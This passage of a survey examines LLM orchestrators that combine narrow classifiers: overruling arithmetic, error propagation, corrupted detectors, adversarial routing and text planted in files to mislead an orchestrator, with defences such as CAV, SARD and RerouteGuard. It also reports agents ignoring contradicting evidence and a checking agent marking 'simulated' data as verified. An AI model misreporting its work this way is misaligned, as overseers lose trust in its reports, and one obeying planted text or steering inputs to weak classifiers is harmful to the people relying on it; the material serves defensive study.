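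On 618 multiple-choice questions, TEA-CXA scored 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for the better tool and 69.3% for an untrained agent that combined both. When the tools disagreed and one of them was right, TEA-CXA picked the right one 63.8% of the time, against 57.5% for the best untrained method and 50% for random choice. The published percentages imply about 174 such disagreements, so TEA-CXA's lead over the best untrained method is only about 11 questions. The tools' overall scores imply that always trusting the better tool would have been right in about 56% of these disagreements, so the best untrained method was barely better than a fixed rule.

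Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, used a pool much closer to the kind this subject is about. Their agent, CSRL, has the same Qwen model as its orchestrator and six specialist tools that estimate whether a given disease is present on a chest X-ray. The agent can call any of them and then gives its own probability p̂. If y is 1 when the disease is present and 0 when it is absent, the main part of the reward is

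1 − (p̂ − y)²,

which is highest on average when the agent reports its true probability. The agent gains an extra 0.1 for being right when the majority of the called tools is wrong, and loses 0.1 for being wrong when the majority is right.

Suppose most of the tools report no disease. If the disease is present, an agent that follows them with a probability of 0.3 scores 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, while one that overrules them with 0.7 scores 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01. If the disease is absent, following them scores 0.91 and overruling them scores 0.51 − 0.1 = 0.41. The agent so benefits from overruling the majority only when it has good reason to. Gan and colleagues also trained the agent more often on X-rays on which the tools disagreed, since it learns little about which tools to trust when they all agree.

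The table gives averages over six test sets. Four of these came from sources not used in training.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CSRL | 82.2% | 57.8% |
| Majority vote, with ties counted as negative | 77.6% | 52.8% |
| Best single tool | 74.7% | 51.0% |
| Best tool for each disease | 73.4% | 51.8% |
| Logistic regression on the tools' outputs | 71.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without tools | 72.9% | 25.7% |

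Choosing the best tool for each disease gave about 80% accuracy on each of the two datasets used for training, but only 49.2% on a pneumonia dataset from elsewhere, where CSRL reached 77.2%. On MIMIC-CXR, one of the training datasets, CSRL was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best tool.

On the three datasets that Gan and colleagues used to test each part of the design, the full system averaged 77.8%. Removing the reward for correct overruling lowered this to 76.8%, and removing the extra training on disagreements lowered it to 75.6%. Limiting the system to one tool per case gave 70.3%, but three tools gave 77.6%, almost as good as six. A smaller orchestrator with 3 billion parameters reached 74.5%. The orchestrator also sees the X-ray itself, so part of the gain may come from its own reading of the image rather than better judgement about the tools.

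Gan and colleagues tested CSRL only on existing chest X-ray data and with a fixed pool of classifiers. Their results are still the best evidence here that a language model can add judgement to a set of narrow classifiers. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the one that copied its graph classifier almost every time.

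## How does an orchestrator's mistake reach the final decision?

An orchestrator's mistake reaches the final label if no later step corrects it. The orchestrator may call the wrong classifier, pass on the wrong task or overrule a correct answer. In failed runs of language-model teams, the first error usually comes early, and in most of these runs no agent acts on the available evidence of the error. In most direct comparisons, a weak coordinator does more damage than a weak worker, though with some models there is no difference. Almost all of this evidence comes from teams of language models, so it may not carry over fully to pools of narrow classifiers.

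### When does overruling help?

Suppose an orchestrator calls the right classifier for 90% of inputs. The right classifier is 95% accurate, and a wrong one gives the right label only 30% of the time. With these invented figures, the returned label is right on

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%

of inputs. The other 11.5% consists of 7 points from misrouted inputs and 4.5 points from the right classifier's own errors. Misrouted inputs are only a tenth of the total, but they account for about 60% of the wrong labels.

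If the orchestrator simply copies what it receives, accuracy stays at 88.5%. With the rates from the earlier example of overruling, where it spoils 5% of right answers and rescues 20% of wrong ones, accuracy falls to 0.885 × 0.95 + 0.115 × 0.20 = 86.4%. It would have to rescue 38.5% of the wrong ones to break even. In general, if the returned label is right with probability p, and the orchestrator spoils a share s of right answers and rescues a share r of wrong ones, overruling helps only if

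r / s > p / (1 − p).

| Accuracy of the returned label | Right answers per wrong one | Rescue rate needed if the orchestrator spoils 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 12% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 20% |
| 88.5% | 7.7 | 38.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 98% | 49 | impossible |

Overruling is less likely to help when the classifiers are more accurate. Once the returned label is right more than about 95.2% of the time, an orchestrator that changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong answer. A better classifier also tends to leave only the difficult errors, which the orchestrator is less likely to catch. Developers who upgrade a classifier should therefore measure again whether overruling improves accuracy.

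The orchestrator's most promising chance to rescue wrong labels is on misrouted inputs. In the example, it could break even by rescuing 63% of the wrong labels on those inputs and none of the others. It would need to notice that it had called the wrong classifier and call a better one, which is probably easier for a language model than outperforming a specialist at reading a scan.

### Why multiplying step accuracies misleads

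Multiplying step accuracies assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Correlation between errors can make the true accuracy higher or lower than the product, as in the two-step runs discussed earlier. For ten steps that are each right 95% of the time, the product is 60%, but the whole run could be right anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time.

Correction can matter even more. The overruling formula describes any step that sometimes spoils a right result and sometimes repairs a wrong one, so it can be applied repeatedly:

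pₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)·pₜ + r·(1 − pₜ).

Over many steps, accuracy settles at r / (r + s), which is 80% when the repair rate r is 20% and the spoiling rate s is 5%. A run that starts out right is still right 81% of the time after ten steps and 80% after fifty. Multiplying together the 95% chance of avoiding spoilage at each step would give only 8% after fifty, because it ignores repairs. The formula also explains the first example, where each review by the orchestrator pulls accuracy towards 80%. This helps a classifier that is right 70% of the time and hurts one that is right 88.5% of the time. Repeated reviews would probably give lower accuracy than the formula predicts, because errors that survive one review tend to be hard to catch in the next.

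*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language-model agents recover when messages between them are lost, delayed or damaged. The task failed in 80.2% of the 15,882 runs with deliberately introduced faults. Among the runs in which the fault affected later steps, about one in ten (1,457) still succeeded.

Among failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign. The figure rose to 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. An orchestrator could cause a similar fault by passing on a classifier's label without the note that the classifier had never been given scans of children, because the message would still look complete to the recipient.

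### A second route for the evidence

How the agents were connected greatly affected how many tasks they completed under communication faults. A flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, a sequential one 3.3% and a hierarchical one 3.2%. Nearly all of the flat arrangement's advantage came at the last handoff, where results go to the agent that checks them or makes the decision. When that message never arrived, the flat arrangement did about 66.5 points better than the others. For faults earlier in the workflow, the difference was under 0.7 points.

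Zhou and colleagues explain that the flat arrangement gave the last agent another way to get the evidence. In matched comparisons, switching to this arrangement recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching to a different language model recovered at most 4.5%. Developers of an orchestrator could therefore send both the classifiers' original outputs and the orchestrator's summary to the person or program that makes the final decision.

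An older study seems to contradict this. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six systems. Performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. But the top agent in these hierarchical systems received answers from several agents that had worked on the same sub-task. Both studies therefore fit the explanation that a system recovers when the deciding agent has a second source, whatever the system's overall shape.

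Some of the errors that Huang and colleagues inserted improved the results. In one case, a second agent noticed an obvious inserted bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older bug that neither agent had mentioned. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the exact figures are out of date.

A central coordinator can also catch errors before they spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. On its measure of error amplification, where a single agent scores 1, teams with a central coordinator scored 4.4 and teams of independent agents scored 17.2. But amplification no longer predicted performance once the analysis included other features of the teams, such as efficiency, so these scores do not mean that a coordinator makes a team four times as reliable. Compared with a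 single agent, centrally coordinated teams did 80.8% better on financial analysis and 50.3% worse on a planning game.

### Predicting how far an error will travel

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method for identifying, before a system fails, which steps amplify errors. It measures how each agent responds to errors, then combines the measurements to predict the effect on the final answer.

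To collect the data, they run each question twice with the same settings, once normally and once with an error inserted. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for four kinds of error, including false facts and invented content. REPA then fits two maps for each agent:

x_in = A·f and x_out = M·x_in.

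Here f lists the changes in everything the agent receives, x_in is the resulting change in its whole input, and x_out is the change in its output. The input map A describes how upstream changes combine, and the response map M describes how strongly the agent responds to them. Both are matrices because one kind of error can turn into another.

Suppose there is only one kind of error and two agents in a row. An inserted error changes the first agent's input by 0.6, and its output changes by half as much, or 0.3. The second agent's input changes by 80% of that, or 0.24, and its output changes by 1.25 times its input. The predicted change in the final answer is therefore

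0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.3.

The first agent dampens the error and the second amplifies it. If the error also reaches the final answer by another path, REPA adds the two contributions. Entries in the maps cannot be negative, so the model can represent an agent that ignores an error, but not two paths whose effects cancel.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six team designs with three Qwen models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A direct regression from the inserted error to the final change, ignoring the steps in between, averaged 0.47. REPA had a smaller advantage in predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. It is therefore better suited to ranking weak points than to forecasting how much damage an error will do.

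The scores measure changes in content, not the probability of a wrong answer, and they depend on the observer. In a separate check, the observer's scores agreed well with those of stronger models for factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well for invented content (0.60). This check did not cover the older scores used for the main prediction results.

#### Using the prediction to repair a team

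REPA can also help locate a fault. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function, REPA identified that agent 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most was right only 43% of the time, because faulty input from other agents can also change an agent's behaviour.

They then used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over giving no evidence, while using 16% more tokens. Much of that gain may come simply from having evidence, so comparing REPA's choice with other placements is a better test of it. On all three models, REPA's choice gave higher accuracy than giving evidence to the first agents in the workflow, and used fewer tokens. Compared with giving evidence to every agent, it used 55% to 60% of the tokens. Accuracy was 4 points higher with the largest model, 2 points lower with the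 smallest and more than 2 points lower with the third.

The same experiments suggest that an orchestrator's error can be so damaging because the orchestrator can misdescribe a task to all its workers at once. When all the agents that shared an input received the same false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, which is closer to the case of a single faulty worker, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

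### Where failed runs go wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs from public collections. Most of the runs came from two systems. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of experts for each task.

The first error that led to the failure typically appeared 18% of the way through a run. The median distance from that error to the visible failure was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. Part of this distance follows from defining the visible failure as the step where the system gives its wrong answer or the run ends. The median distance was 18 steps for Magentic-One and 5 for CaptainAgent, which has much shorter runs.

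In 10 of the 95 runs, all from CaptainAgent, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task. These made up 17% of CaptainAgent's 59 failures. The experts in these runs may have worked correctly on the wrong problem. An orchestrator of classifiers would make a similar mistake if a doctor asked whether a lung nodule had grown and the orchestrator had the classifier check only whether a nodule was present. The classifier's result could be correct without answering the doctor's question.

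*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the agent responsible for a failure, attributes 18% to 29% of failures to orchestrators or planners. Their mistakes, such as choosing an unsuitable agent or dividing a task badly, may not become visible until much later.

#### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent, for example, noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

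No response fully removed the error in any of the 95 runs, even though an agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 of them. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress record that can show when the team is stuck in a loop, and it often responded with a new plan. The new plan usually changed the next action but kept the false belief that caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

This last result comes from a sample of failed runs only, which leaves out any run in which an agent caught an error and went on to succeed. It therefore shows how corrections fail, but not how often. Wang and colleagues also used a language model, Claude, to annotate the runs. In 88 of the runs, people had labelled a decisive mistake, and Claude's choice of first error was within one step of it in 59% of those runs.

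Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would often not have helped. According to the annotations, it would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

#### Answers that no agent gave

In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One failures in the full collection, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures. If a language model that orchestrates classifiers stops like this before giving a label, the software should record an abstention instead of a default such as "benign".

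### When every agent leaves the check to another

An error can also survive because no agent takes responsibility for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on several tasks. One task was to build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

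The classifier was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the builders had to choose between missing more cases and overspending. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent did. The share fell by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but by only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so the results do not show that teams of stronger models are always worse.

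Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished classifier on real data and to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically clear.

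This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove the cause. The analysis compares runs that happened to differ in these behaviours, so something else may explain part of the link. The language model that recorded the behaviours also had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced what it recorded, even though it had to support each finding with a quotation. On the news task, these behaviours consistently helped explain the gap only for Opus 4.7.

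Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions focused on safety. A group chat gave mixed results. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with an ordinary team.

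These teams built a classifier instead of calling existing ones, but a similar gap in responsibility could easily appear in an orchestrator's pool of classifiers. A narrow classifier cannot detect that it has received the wrong patient's scan or that its label conflicts with the notes. If the orchestrator relies on its classifiers for these checks, no part of the system checks the final label. Developers can explicitly assign that job to the orchestrator and allow it to call another classifier or abstain.

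### Is a faulty coordinator worse than a faulty worker?

The fairest test puts the same weakness in each position. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a planner that divides up a task and an executor that carries out the steps with tools. It used 84 office, banking and travel tasks and repeated each test five times. The table shows the share of tasks completed. The first model in each pair is the "strong" one.

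| Models | Both strong | Weak executor only | Weak planner only | Both weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

With the GPT models, a weak planner lowered the score by more than 21 points, while a weak executor made no clear difference. With Gemini, both lowered the score substantially, the weak planner somewhat more. The DeepSeek models were about equally good at these tasks, so swapping them changed little. Unexpectedly, the weak GPT planner did better with the weak executor than with the strong one, so how well two models work together may matter as well as how capable each one is.

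In an earlier study, Huang and colleagues gave the same kind of fault to either the agent that assigned work or the one that carried it out. On 164 programming problems, the Camel system scored 25.3% with a faulty task-giver and 29.3% with a faulty worker. MetaGPT scored 22.0% and 26.8%. Each difference amounts to only seven or eight problems, but both are in the same direction as most of the results from Dong and colleagues.

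*AOrchestra* (2026) reports the effect of changing only the coordinator. The system was 80.0% accurate when Gemini 3 Flash both coordinated and did the work, but 57.0% accurate when the much smaller Qwen3-8B coordinated instead. This still beat Gemini 3 Flash working alone in a standard agent loop, which scored 49.1%, so even a weak coordinator can be worth having. Further training of the small coordinator raised the score to 68.5%.

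Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, varied the sizes of the orchestrator and its workers, using Qwen3 models and a set of questions that require tools. When an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator reasoned step by step before acting, it scored 23.0% with 1.7-billion-parameter workers and 23.6% with 32-billion-parameter workers. Without that reasoning, it scored 7.9% and 13.3%, so larger workers helped more when the orchestrator planned badly.

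Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator limits how well these systems perform, but their results show a clearer benefit from letting it reason than from making it larger. When reasoning was switched on for every agent and the workers had 8 billion parameters, an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters scored 24.8% and one with 32 billion scored 21.2%. Developers with a small orchestrator may therefore gain more by switching on its reasoning than by replacing it with a larger model.

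None of these comparisons used narrow classifiers. With a pool of specialists, the damage from a fault depends largely on how many inputs it affects. Suppose ten classifiers each handle a tenth of the inputs, with the same accuracy figures as in the first example, and the orchestrator copies their labels. If one classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, system accuracy falls by 1.8 points. If routing accuracy falls by the same amount, from 90% to 70%, system accuracy falls by 13 points. But if that classifier handled 80% of the inputs, its fault would lower system accuracy by 14.4 points, slightly more than the routing fault.

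## What happens when classifiers are corrupted or the routing is attacked?

Small orchestrators perform badly when an attacker corrupts even one of their classifiers. In a test with four network detectors, one corrupted detector cut the accuracy of two open-weight models from nearly 100% to between 50% and 72%, mostly because the models stopped giving answers. An attacker can also alter the input so that it goes to the wrong classifier, or plant misleading text where the orchestrator will read it. Defences exist against each of these threats, but most work against only one.

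In the invented file scanner, with its PDF, script and image detectors, the threats would look like this:

- Someone takes over the server that runs the PDF detector and makes it return "benign" for malicious files. This attacker controls a classifier's outputs.
- The sender alters a malicious script so that the orchestrator routes it to the image detector. This attacker controls the input.
- A comment inside the file, or a misleading description of one of the detectors, leads the orchestrator to clear the file. This attacker controls text that the orchestrator reads.

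### Corrupted detectors

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) measures how corrupted detector outputs affect language models that investigate network traffic. Each input is a flow, which summarises one network connection in 82 numbers and is labelled as benign or as one of five kinds of attack. Of the four detectors, a random forest and XGBoost each combine many decision trees, and the third is a single small decision tree that stands in for hand-written rules. These three are at least 99.3% accurate. The fourth, an Isolation Forest, learned only from benign traffic, returns only "benign" or "anomalous", and is 81.3% accurate.

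The attacker picks k of the four detectors and replaces their outputs with the same wrong label. An attack flow is labelled "benign", and a benign flow gets a randomly chosen attack label. The false labels carry confidences typical of the detector's correct answers, so the confidences can't be used to spot them. The attacker cannot change the traffic or the orchestrator's instructions. In one version, the same detectors stay corrupted for a long block of flows, and in the other, the corrupted detectors change from flow to flow.

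Each orchestrator received the four outputs with their confidences and could return a label or abstain. The table shows accuracy, counting abstentions as errors, and gives a range where results differed between the two versions of the attack.

| Method | No detector corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 50–54% | 16–21% | 0% |
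| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning step by step | 100% | 69% | 32–39% | 10–13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 99% | 86–88% | 35–42% | 2% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 71–72% | 28–31% | 0% |
| Vote weighted by measured reliability | 100% | 98% | 53–55% | 7% |

The drop with one corrupted detector seems too steep, given that the other three are uncorrupted. The Isolation Forest probably misses many attacks, so one corrupted detector often ties the vote at two to two. The plain majority vote, which breaks ties at random, fell about as far as Qwen did.

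With one corrupted detector, however, the vote returned the attacker's label on 28% to 29% of flows, while the two models without step-by-step reasoning did so on at most 2% and mostly abstained. An abstention sends the flow to a human analyst, which is much better than clearing an attack, although an attacker could use abstentions to overload the analysts. With three corrupted detectors, the models lost this protection and returned the attacker's label on 39% to 61% of flows. Step-by-step reasoning made them return it more often.

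The explanations suggest that the models simply counted how many detectors agreed. When the models abstained on corrupted evidence, 94% of the explanations cited conflict between the detectors, even where three of the four agreed. When they followed the attacker, 95% cited the number of detectors in agreement, which the attacker controls.

#### Honest disagreement and false confidence

Llama also performed poorly with no attacker present. On 300 flows where the detectors disagreed, weighted voting and the Dawid–Skene method were at least 99% accurate. Llama abstained on 63% of these flows, and step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy from 37% to 23%. The three detectors that identify the type of attack disagree on 0.67% of flows, or about 2,400 a day at this network's volume. If Llama abstained on 63% of those, analysts would receive roughly 1,500 easy cases a day.

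Zhang then corrupted one detector and varied only the confidence it reported. As that confidence rose, the models abstained more often, but none adopted the wrong label more often. No model adopted it on more than 9% of flows. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of flows when the false label came with 50% confidence and on 13% when it came with 99%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B abstained on 29% to 48% of flows, more than the 7B model at every confidence level.

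This seems to conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues that agents often adopt the output of a single corrupted tool. The results probably differ because Zhang's models also had three other detectors contradicting the false one. In both cases, the reported confidence can't be trusted, because calibration describes how a detector behaved on past data, and an attacker who controls the detector can make it report any number.

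### Checking the labels against the raw traffic

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV), compares the detectors' labels with evidence that a corrupted detector cannot change. It has four steps:

1. Every detector gets an equal vote, and the system ignores the reported confidences. The support for a label y, written s(y), is the share of detectors whose output is consistent with it. "Anomalous" is consistent with all five kinds of attack.
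2. The system measures conflict as C = 1 − max s(y).
3. It compares the flow with known examples from the training data. For each label y, the trust score is
   T(x, y) = (distance to the nearest example with any other label) / (distance to the nearest example labelled y).
   A score above 1 means that the flow is closer to known examples of y than to anything else.
4. If C is at most 0.25 and the trust score also favours the winner of the vote, the system issues that label. Otherwise it escalates the flow.

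Either a fixed rule or a language model then handles the escalated flows. The rule takes the two labels with the most support, picks the one with the higher trust score if that score is above 1, and abstains otherwise. The language model receives the outputs, the trust scores and a warning that agreement between detectors is not proof.

Suppose an attacker makes the random forest and XGBoost return "benign" for a DDoS attack, which floods a server with traffic from many machines. The small tree returns "DDoS" and the Isolation Forest "anomalous". "Benign" and "DDoS" then have two votes each, so C is 0.5 and the system escalates the flow. If the nearest benign example is at distance 6 and the nearest DDoS example at distance 2, with the other attacks further away, the trust scores are 0.33 for benign and 3 for DDoS, so the rule picks DDoS.

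If the attacker also controls the small tree, there are three votes for "benign" and C is only 0.25, so the conflict measure alone would accept the false label. The system still escalates the flow because the trust score disagrees with the vote. But the only uncorrupted output, "anomalous", fits all five attacks equally well, and DDoS may not be among the two leading candidates. If it isn't, the rule abstains.

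| Method | One detector corrupted | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV with the fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| CAV with Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| CAV with Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |
| Weighted vote, with the nearest example as a fifth voter | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Nearest example alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule never issued the attacker's label. With two corrupted detectors, it beat both language models, partly because the models abstained on 5% to 8% of flows that they could have labelled using the trust score. The models did better than the rule only with three corrupted detectors, and of those four differences, only Qwen's 8-point gain was statistically clear.

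The last row of the table raises a problem for the whole design. Copying the label of the nearest reference example was right every time, and developers who had a check this good would not need the detectors. Corrupting the detectors leaves the raw features intact, and the test flows came from the same laboratory recordings as the reference examples.

#### Why weights and extra evidence made things worse

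An earlier version of CAV weighted each detector by the log-odds of its reliability, as estimated by the Dawid–Skene method. But two detectors that an attacker has corrupted in the same way agree constantly, so the method rates them as near-perfect, as it does with identical classifiers. With two detectors corrupted for a long block, this version escalated only 58% of flows, and the true label was among the two candidates for only 60%. With equal weights, the system escalated every flow, and the true label was a candidate in 99.5% of cases. The change also raised the rule's accuracy from 77% to 100%.

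The earlier version also gave the language model a list of the features that had most influenced XGBoost. The list rarely helped to tell two attacks apart, since every kind of attack looks unusual compared with normal traffic. Removing it raised Qwen's accuracy from 77% to 96% under the same attack. In a pilot test, Zhang also showed the model a combined probability for each label. When three detectors were corrupted, this probability looked like new evidence but came from the same false outputs, and the model followed the corrupted majority on nearly every flow.

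Many of the remaining mistakes were misreadings of the trust score. In all 307 cases where a model in this earlier system adopted the attacker's label, the score favoured the true label, yet 88% of the explanations cited it in support of the wrong one. A fixed rule cannot make that mistake, because it only compares two numbers. Replacing the numbers with a statement such as "supports DoS" raised accuracy to 100% for Qwen and to between 94% and 100% for Llama. Zhang made this change after seeing the test failures, so it needs a new test.

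#### When the check itself is wrong

To make the check less accurate, Zhang gave between 5% and 30% of the reference examples a random wrong label. The accuracy of the nearest example alone fell to between 90% and 59%. With no more than one corrupted detector, CAV then did about as badly as the check, and even overruled four correct detectors. In the same cases, using the nearest example as a fifth voter stayed at least 98% accurate, because the uncorrupted detectors could outvote it.

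With two corrupted detectors, CAV scored higher at every noise level. With three, CAV with a language model fell from 81% to 52% as noise increased, while the five-way vote fell from 27% to 7%. The better design depends on how many detectors an attacker is likely to reach. If all the classifiers run on one company's server, an attacker could take them over together, which favours CAV, but the extra vote may be safer if they come from separate suppliers.

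With at most one corrupted detector, the rule-based CAV abstained on 87% to 92% of the flows where the nearest-example check was wrong, while the Qwen-based CAV almost always adopted the false result.

CAV called the language model on only 0.7% of clean flows, but on 54% of flows when one detector was corrupted and on all flows when two or more were. A sudden rise in these calls is therefore a warning that detectors may be corrupted. The tests used small models and an attacker that did not adapt to the defence.

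### Attacks that change the input

An attacker without access to the classifiers can try to change which one the system calls. Montreuil and colleagues analyse such attacks on learned deferral rules in their 2025 paper on adversarial robustness. They assume the attacker can replace the input x with any x′ within a small distance γ of it, such as an image changed too little for a person to notice.

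In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants r(x′) ≠ j*, where r is the router, x′ is the altered input and j* is the best expert for the original input. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants r(x′) = t, where t is an expert the attacker chooses, such as the weakest one or one that earns the attacker a fee for each query. To find such an input, the attacker uses a surrogate loss, as developers do when they train the router.

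#### SARD

The defence, called SARD, trains the router against the worst change the attacker could make. Suppose the system can use its own model or any of J experts. Let cⱼ be the cost of option j, and let τⱼ be the total cost of all the other options. The worst-case deferral loss is

Σⱼ τⱼ · maxₓ′ 1[r(x′) ≠ j] + (1 − J) · Σⱼ cⱼ.

The loss is the cost of the chosen option if no allowed change alters the router's choice, and the sum of all the options' costs otherwise. With three options whose costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, choosing the first gives a loss of 0.1 if the choice is stable and 0.8 if it is unstable. The actual cost could never exceed 0.5, so the definition is pessimistic, but it strongly penalises unstable choices.

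In training, SARD minimises a surrogate for this loss. For each option j, weighted by τⱼ, it adds up

Φ(r/ρ; x, j) + ν · maxₓ′ ‖Δ(x′, j) − Δ(x, j)‖.

The first term is an ordinary surrogate loss for choosing j. In the second term, Δ lists the gaps between j's score and every other option's score, so training penalises a router whose gaps change a lot when the input changes slightly. The constants ρ and ν set the balance between accuracy and stability.

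Montreuil and colleagues prove a consistency bound that limits the excess worst-case loss to a constant times the excess surrogate loss, plus a term for errors in the system's own model. The bound assumes the router can keep its scores at least ρ apart under every allowed change. It compares SARD's loss with the minimum of a different, lower function, so the right-hand side may not shrink to zero even with perfect training. Like ordinary consistency, the bound does not certify any particular error rate under attack.

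#### What the attacks did

The clearest results come from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The system's own model was 61.0% accurate. Three simulated experts were 53.9%, 45.1% and 5.8% accurate, and the attacker knew the third was weak. The table shows the whole system's accuracy.

| Attack | Standard router | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% |
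| Towards the system's own model | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Towards expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Under three of the targeted attacks, the standard system's accuracy almost exactly matched that of the option the attacker chose, which suggests the attacks redirected nearly every image. With SARD, accuracy stayed within five points of its normal level under the targeted attacks.

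SARD's resistance to attack came with a 5.8-point drop in accuracy on clean images. On these figures, using SARD improves average accuracy if more than about 15% of inputs are untargeted attacks, or if more than about 10% are attacks that steer inputs to the weakest expert. A malware scanner might face such rates. A hospital probably would not, so SARD would probably be worth using there only if a single successful attack could do exceptional harm.

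When there was no attack, SARD reduced performance much less on the other two tasks. For predicting house prices, both routers had an error of 0.17 without an attack. An attack that steered inputs towards the weakest expert raised the error to 0.41 for the standard router and 0.18 for SARD. For finding objects in photographs, an untargeted attack lowered the standard system's score from 44.4 to 9.7 and SARD's from 43.9 to 39.0.

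These attacks are demanding because they use the router's internal gradients, which an outsider would rarely have. But SARD's training and testing used the same type of attack, and a different type might do more damage. The theory also assumes that altering the input leaves the experts' answers unchanged, but an attacker who alters a file could mislead both the router and the detector it chooses.

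#### Routers that read text

An attacker can manipulate a router that reads text by adding words to a query. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for a single text t that works on many queries q, by maximising the average probability that the router picks the attacker's target model when given t followed by q. They consider three goals for the attacker: raising the operator's costs, lowering the quality of answers, and sending harmful requests to a model with weaker safeguards.

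The attacks targeted four routers that choose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B. Raising costs was the easiest goal. Against a router built on Llama-3-8B, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time on nearly all benchmarks. The text they added tended to resemble a complex query, which pushed simple questions over the threshold for the stronger model. A detector placed in front of the router caught all the known attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average.

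An attacker can pursue a version of the second goal against a pool of narrow classifiers by getting a malicious input routed to a classifier that cannot recognise it. In many pools the weak point will be obvious, since an image detector, for example, cannot detect a malicious script.

Some systems also retrain their router on its own past decisions. An attacker could exploit this slowly by submitting many queries that teach the router to misjudge a whole type of input. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) raises this risk but does not test it. Random audits, in which the system sometimes calls a classifier the router would not have chosen, would make such drift easier to notice.

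### Misleading tool descriptions

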